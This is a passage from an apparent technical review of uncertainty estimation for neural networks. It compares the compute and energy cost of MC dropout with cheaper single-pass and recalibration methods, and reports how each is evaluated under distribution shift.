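Extra processors can bring latency back down, but they don't reduce the energy that the passes use. If a processor draws 10 watts while it works, a 25 ms pass uses 0.25 joules and twenty passes use 5 joules, whether they run one after another or on twenty processors at once. For a camera at 30 frames a second, single passes would draw an average of 7.5 watts and MC dropout 150 watts. A 50 watt-hour battery would last nearly seven hours with single passes and 20 minutes with MC dropout.

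Real ratios will differ, because processors also draw power when idle and often work more efficiently on full batches. Measurements would be more useful than this arithmetic, but Sarhangzadeh et al. and Özdemir et al. report only times, and Klein's tests on ARM processors did not include MC dropout.

De Jong and colleagues judge that a 100-fold increase in computation can be prohibitive for continuous monitoring of heart or brain signals. They give no timings to support this, and the obstacle may well be energy rather than speed. If a wearable monitor takes 20 ms to analyse each ten-second stretch of heartbeat, a hundred passes would take 2 s. The monitor would still keep up, but its processor would be busy 20% of the time instead of 0.2%.

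The extra computing time matters much less when nobody is waiting for the answer. A neurologist typically needs about two hours to score one night's sleep recording by hand, so a program that takes a few extra minutes to mark the doubtful parts could still save a lot of work. De Jong and colleagues suggest that, with a slower sampling method, a delay of hours or even days may be justified if it leads to a better diagnosis. They also advise testing an ordinary network alongside any Bayesian one, to check that the improvement is worth the added computation.

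Training time can be the tighter limit in other medical uses. Some systems for controlling devices with brain signals need a separate model for each user, and training several networks per person can take too long. This makes an ensemble hard to use, even though its predictions need few passes. MC dropout needs only one trained network per person.

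## Trials of cheaper substitutes

MC dropout needs only one trained network but many forward passes per prediction, and most proposed substitutes try to reduce the passes without adding networks. Comparing them requires knowing how much compute each prediction takes and whether anyone has tested the method on shifted data. The papers tend to measure compute carefully, but many barely test calibration under shift.

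### Dropout with fewer full passes

The simplest saving is to store the result of the layers before the first dropout layer, which is the same in every pass, and rerun only the rest. When the rest takes a fraction f of the computation, T passes cost

1 + (T − 1)f

times as much as one pass. For f = 5% and T = 20, that is 1.95.

In *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, Ma and Kaewell (2020) found that the layers before dropout took about 25 times as long to run as the rest of a network that recognises radio transmitters by their signals. At that ratio, if only the later layers are repeated, 20 passes take 1.7 times as long as one, and the 500 passes they used take 20 times as long.

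The network learned to recognise 44 transmitters and had to flag signals from four others as unknown. Ma and Kaewell also altered each pass's output before averaging, raising a top probability of 0.92 or more to 1 and making all classes equally likely if the top probability was below 0.50. At most thresholds this flagged unknown signals at least as well as plain averaging, but the result is no longer usable as a probability, since the altered confidence is 1 even if every pass gives 0.93. They did not measure calibration. Their method is a form of last-layer dropout, which gave little protection on corrupted images in the 2019 benchmark.

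Neighbouring video frames are almost the same, so single passes over successive frames can replace repeated passes over one frame. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, ran a road-scene network once per frame with a new dropout mask and checked how far the labels for each pixel agreed over the last few frames. The same pass can also supply the prediction that the car uses. The network's error stayed at 0.21 up to a dropout rate of 0.4 and rose to 0.22 at 0.6. This is surprising because they added the dropout layers after training, and other networks may be less robust.

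This rolling version can't separate model uncertainty from movement. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.46 m between frames at 30 frames a second, and 3.7 m over a window of nine frames, so the edges of objects move across pixels. The average disagreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.033 with three frames to 0.065 with nine. Increasing the number of passes on a single frame raised it only from 0.032 to 0.035, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.022 for three passes on one frame. At the lowest frame rate, the nine-frame score reached 0.118.

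Vogt and colleagues tested under shift, but with five ordinary passes per image instead of the rolling version. The rank correlation between an image's uncertainty and its error was 0.77 at night and 0.68 by day. It was 0.66 in snow and 0.74 in clear weather. Ordinary dropout therefore ranked shifted images about as well as familiar ones, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy.

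### Means and variances in a single pass

Instead of sampling masks, a network can calculate their approximate effect. Suppose the inputs to a unit have means μ and variances σ², the weights are w and the dropout rate is r. If the inputs are independent, then before the bias is added,

mean = (1 − r) Σ wμ, variance = Σ w² [(1 − r)σ² + r(1 − r)μ²].

The σ² term carries forward uncertainty from earlier layers, and the μ² term is the uncertainty that dropout adds at this layer. With fixed inputs of 3 and 2, weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2, the output can be 5, 3, 2 or 0, and the formulas give the correct mean of 4 and variance of 2.08.

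Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, extended this calculation to convolutional networks. They replaced each unit's true distribution with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, then worked out how ReLU changes it. They then drew many sets of logits from the final Gaussian and averaged their softmax outputs, which took little time because the network had to run only once.

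The method treats the units in a layer as independent, but under real dropout, losing one unit affects many units in the next layer together. For example, if two units both copy the same random value with variance 1, their sum has variance 4, but the method gives 2.

On two small Nvidia boards, the method of Qendro and colleagues took at most 20% longer than an ordinary forward pass and needed at most 5% more memory. MC dropout took up to 28 times as long as their method, and energy use followed a similar pattern. Their method recognised activities such as walking and cycling from motion-sensor data with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for MC dropout with 30 passes. An approximation would not normally beat the method it approximates by this much. One possible reason is that Qendro and colleagues also feed the spread of the training data into the first layer, which ordinary MC dropout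 does not do. They added rotated sensors, background noise and other disturbances to their data, but their accuracy figures combine disturbed and clean recordings, so the figures are weak evidence of how the method performs under shift.

### Dropout hardware

Special hardware can reduce the energy each pass uses. *Scale-Dropout* (Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit that does its arithmetic inside magnetic memory, which avoids moving the weights to a separate processor. The weights and activations are all −1 or +1, and each layer multiplies its sums by a learned list of scale factors. During a pass, each layer randomly applies or skips its list. The whole network needs only one random component, whereas earlier designs typically needed one for each neuron.

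Ahmed and colleagues report energy savings of more than 100 times over the previous state of the art and better uncertainty estimates than related methods, and their tests included out-of-distribution data. However, the design needs a binary network trained for this purpose and still requires several passes. It also has far fewer possible masks. Ten layers with one on/off choice each give 1,024 versions of the network, while ordinary dropout on 20 units gives more than a million.

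### Laplace approximations in practice

A last-layer Laplace approximation replaces the repeated passes with a formula based on a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, of the kind Kristiadi and colleagues used. One run over the training data is enough to fit the Gaussian. For a new image, the network calculates the image's features φ in a single pass, and the formula lowers the confidence according to the variance of the logits.

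Storing the Gaussian takes some care. A last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights, so a full covariance matrix would have about 4 trillion entries. A common shortcut keeps a matrix A for the features and a matrix B for the classes, about 5.2 million entries in all, and calculates the variance of class k's logit as

φᵀAφ · B_kk.

This needs about 4 million multiplications per image, which adds around 0.1% to the computation of a 50-layer image network.

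Laplace approximations perform fairly well under shift. *Laplace Redux* (2021) compared several variants and found a closed-form, last-layer version the most robust. It also combined calibration on familiar data with robustness under shift better than the other methods tested. The paper also tested Laplace methods on five real shifts, including a change of hospital. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) uses the last-layer version as its baseline because it had already proved competitive with treating every layer as uncertain, while requiring much less computation.

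In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), sampling weights from the Gaussian of a Laplace approximation and running the network with them was significantly worse at OOD detection than the best Bayesian methods. The closed formula avoids this weakness because it doesn't sample weights, but it is still limited by feature overlap, like any Bayesian last layer.

### Distance-aware networks

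Other single-pass methods are designed to preserve distances inside the network, so that an unusual image also gets unusual features. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) does this by limiting how much each layer's output can change for a given change in its input. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, the layer multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. This guarantee is loose, because with c = 0.5, ten layers could still shrink the distance by a factor of about 1,000. The final layer is a Gaussian process, which gives a larger variance to features far from those of the training data.

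*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* includes SNGP in a small test where the training data leave out the middle of the input range. SNGP's variance rose in the gap, but its accuracy was 84.4% and its calibration error 0.099, the worst of four methods. The network had a single hidden layer of eight units, so this is a poor test of a method intended for deep networks. Lehmann and colleagues tried a Gaussian process layer on satellite images, with mixed results, but this is only a partial comparison with SNGP because they did not retrain the encoders to preserve distances.

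Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) also limits how much the layers can distort distances, but it keeps the ordinary softmax output. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats a new image as unfamiliar if its density is low under all of them. This takes one forward pass and a quick density calculation. The density ranks images by familiarity but doesn't lower their softmax confidence, so a user who wants probabilities needs another rule to combine the two. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, a density estimate detected unfamiliar images somewhat better than softmax entropy, but it couldn't pick out those with familiar features.

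### Fixed masks and distillation

Masksembles replaces the random masks of MC dropout with a small fixed set, chosen before training and reused for prediction. With four masks, each input needs four passes through one stored network. The masks can range from sharing no units, which makes the four versions of the network act like separate smaller networks, to being identical, which makes them act like one. Less overlap lets the versions disagree more but leaves each with less capacity. Because the masks never change, the same image always gets the same answer, without the sampling error of a few random passes. The mechanism alone doesn't determine how much the four versions will disagree on a shifted image, since they still share weights and may make the same mistake.

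Distillation moves the repeated passes into training. A teacher network runs MC dropout on each training image, and a student network learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities in one pass. The student minimises

−Σ q_k log p_k,

where q_k is the teacher's average for class k and p_k is the student's own probability. With 50,000 images and 50 passes each, the teacher needs 2.5 million passes once, and every later prediction needs only one. A student trained this way learns nothing about the spread between passes, although it can also learn to predict the spread if the teacher supplies it.

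The student learns to match the teacher only on its training images. If the teacher's passes give different predictions for foggy images but the student trains only on clear ones, it gets no training signal to be less confident in fog. Adding foggy images to the training set could help, and they don't need labels because the teacher provides the targets. But even a perfect copy would share the teacher's faults, including the overconfidence that MC dropout still shows on heavily corrupted images.

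### Recalibrating with unlabelled images

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of using information about the shift in temperature scaling.

One substitute is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labelled images that resemble the new ones. The weights come from a classifier that tells old images from new ones by their features. Salvador and colleagues tested two versions, CPCS and TransCal. Both need new weights for every new shift.

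Their own method makes damaged copies of the old labelled images:

1. Keep one undamaged set and make five more by pixelating it at rising levels.
2. Fit a temperature on each of the six sets.
3. Average the network's confidence on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest.

About 100 new images are enough for the third step. A simpler variant pools all six sets and fits one temperature, so it needs no new images. The table shows ECE for ImageNetV2, for black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, and for twelve changes of visual style in Office-Home.

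| Correction | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Office-Home, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| Weighting, CPCS | 0.053 | 0.388 | 0.139 |
| Weighting, TransCal | 0.123 | 0.522 | 0.113 |
| Closest damaged set | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| Pooled damaged sets | 0.047 | 0.159 | 0.125 |

Weighting assumes that the old data contain images like the new ones. Few photographs look like sketches, and both versions of weighting made calibration far worse than doing nothing. On Office-Home, TransCal had the lowest average ECE. The networks there had already trained on unlabelled images in the new style, with a method that makes old and new features similar. This probably created enough overlap for weighting to work.

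Choosing the closest damaged set assumes that a given average confidence implies the same accuracy under pixelation as under the real shift. On Office-Home, the method had exactly the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling in four of the twelve cases, so it probably chose the undamaged set each time. Training on the new style may have kept confidence high even where accuracy was low, which would make a hard set of images look easy.

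### Mixing calibrators for easy and hard data

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, get their hard examples without damaging any images. They start with 25,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, keep all those that the network gets wrong, and keep only one correct picture for every ten wrong ones. Accuracy on this hard set is 9.1%. They fit one correction on the original set and another on the hard set, then mix the corrected logits using the weight

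α = average confidence on new images / average confidence on old images.

Suppose the logits need to be multiplied by 0.8 on the easy set and by 0.2 on the hard set. If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, α is 0.75 and the mixed multiplier is 0.65, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1.54. On familiar images α is close to 1, so the ordinary correction hardly changes.

For a 152-layer network on sketches, adding mixing to temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.158 to 0.104. Adding it to a more flexible correction that fits a curve lowered ECE from 0.196 to 0.069. At the highest level of damage in ImageNet-C, the curve-fitting correction had an ECE of 0.115 by itself and 0.048 with mixing, compared with 0.088 for a deep ensemble. The corrected network needs one forward pass per image.

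The method assumes that confidence falls as images get harder, even if it doesn't fall far enough. ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately hard photographs, nearly violates this assumption, and mixing lowered the ECE of the fitted curve on it only from 0.454 to 0.311. Zou and colleagues found that the calculated weight was further from the best value on very hard sets, and they expect adversarial attacks to cause similar trouble. Any method that uses one average for a whole batch also has difficulty with mixed batches, because a single weight for a batch of half clear and half foggy images will be a compromise between the two.

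### Density-aware calibration for 3D detection

A density estimate can instead adjust the correction for each prediction separately. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, did this for networks that find vehicles, people and other objects around a car. The network describes each possible object by a list of 256 numbers. The researchers estimated how common such lists were among correctly detected training objects, and used

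T(z) = T · [1 + γ tanh(s · z)],

where z is the new object's log-density, measured in standard deviations from the average on the calibration data. The labelled calibration data determine T and s, and γ limits the adjustment. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.2, the temperature always lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so one odd density can't change the confidence too much, but a severe shift may need a larger correction. They applied the same idea to other corrections, including a fitted step curve.

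The ECE here is a version for detection, which compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. The "fitted curve" columns use a separate curve for each class of object.

| Test | No correction | Fitted curve | Fitted curve with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, damaged images | 0.130 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| Laser scanner, damaged data | 0.225 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

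Most of the improvement on damaged data came from the ordinary curve. Density helped more with the change of city, but in some conditions it raised the error, from 0.074 to 0.090 for the laser scanner in snow and from 0.059 to 0.069 for the camera in fog. The method assumes that unusual features mean less accurate predictions, and that the relation measured on familiar data still holds after the shift. Snow may change the features in a way that doesn't match the loss of accuracy. Accuracy can also fall while the features barely change, as it did for Lehmann's satellite encoders under cloud.

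For a batch of 300 objects on a data-centre processor, a DDU-style mixture of Gaussians took 0.58 ms and a more flexible density model took 8.99 ms. For the camera, the flexible model lowered the error on damaged data only from 0.074 to 0.072, so the mixture would often be the better choice.

MC dropout was a poor fit for this task. Every pass produces its own set of boxes, and the software has to group the boxes that belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, this grouping merged neighbouring objects. On familiar camera images, six passes raised the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.095 and made detection slightly less accurate. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not report MC dropout's results on the damaged data.

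### Priors that adapt to new inputs

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* proposes an adaptive prior that changes with each new input, and so does the posterior. Suppose one feature has the value ½ in every training example. The data then can't separate that feature's weight from the constant term, and any combination of the two with the same total effect fits equally well. When a new example has a different value for that feature, these combinations give different predictions, so uncertainty should rise.

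The method, called VIDS, adds a small network that takes the average features of the training data and the features of the new input, and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the last layer. A prediction needs one pass through the main network, one through the small network and several samples of the last layer, which take little compute.

Training the small network requires examples of shift, which VIDS gets by drawing small random samples from the training data. Some of these samples will, by chance, have an unusual mix of inputs. The paper proves that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new data, provided the training data contain every kind of input found in the new data.

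The theorem can require a very large number of samples. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 10% of the training images were damaged, compared with 90% of the test images. The chance that at least half the images in a random sample of 20 training images are damaged is about 1 in 140,000, and with the reported settings, training drew about 250 samples. The theorem therefore can't explain the results. VIDS was more accurate than three rival methods in all six image experiments, but the paper reports calibration error only for the synthetic test with a gap, where it was 0.011 for VIDS and 0.018 for the next best method.

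### Costs and shift tests side by side

In the table, "old" data come from the training setting and "new" data from the shifted one. Retraining refers to the main network.

| Substitute | Passes per input | Storage | Retraining | Data needed | Evidence under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached dropout | One full, many short | One network | No, if trained with late dropout | None extra | Flags unknown transmitters; weak on corrupted images |
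| Rolling dropout | One per frame | One network | No | Video | Only for the ordinary five-pass version |
| Means and variances | One, up to 20% slower | One network | No, if trained with dropout | Spread of old data | No separate test |
| Scale dropout hardware | Several, at low energy | One binary network | Yes | Old labelled data | Tests on OOD data |
| Last-layer Laplace | One | Network and covariance | No | Old labelled data | Good, including tests on real shifts |
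| SNGP | One | Network and Gaussian process layer | Yes | Old labelled data | Poor in one tiny test; mixed for a similar layer |
| DDU | One, plus density | Network and class Gaussians | Usually | Old labelled data | Similar densities help with ranking and recalibration |
| Masksembles | One per mask | Network and masks | Yes | Old labelled data | Unclear |
| Distillation | One | Student network | Yes, a student | Teacher's outputs | Limited by the teacher |
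| Importance weighting | One | Network and temperature | No | Old labelled and new unlabelled data | Best on Office-Home; harmful on sketches |
| Closest damaged set | One | Network and six temperatures | No | Old labelled data, about 100 new images | Good on sketches; no help on Office-Home |
| Easy and hard calibrators | One | Network and two corrections | No | Old labelled and new unlabelled data | Large gains; still poor on ImageNet-A |
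| Density-aware calibration | One, plus density | Network and density model | No | Old labelled data | Small average gains; worse in some weather |
| Adaptive prior | One, plus last-layer samples | Network and small extra network | Last layer only | Old labelled data | Higher accuracy; calibration measured only on synthetic data |
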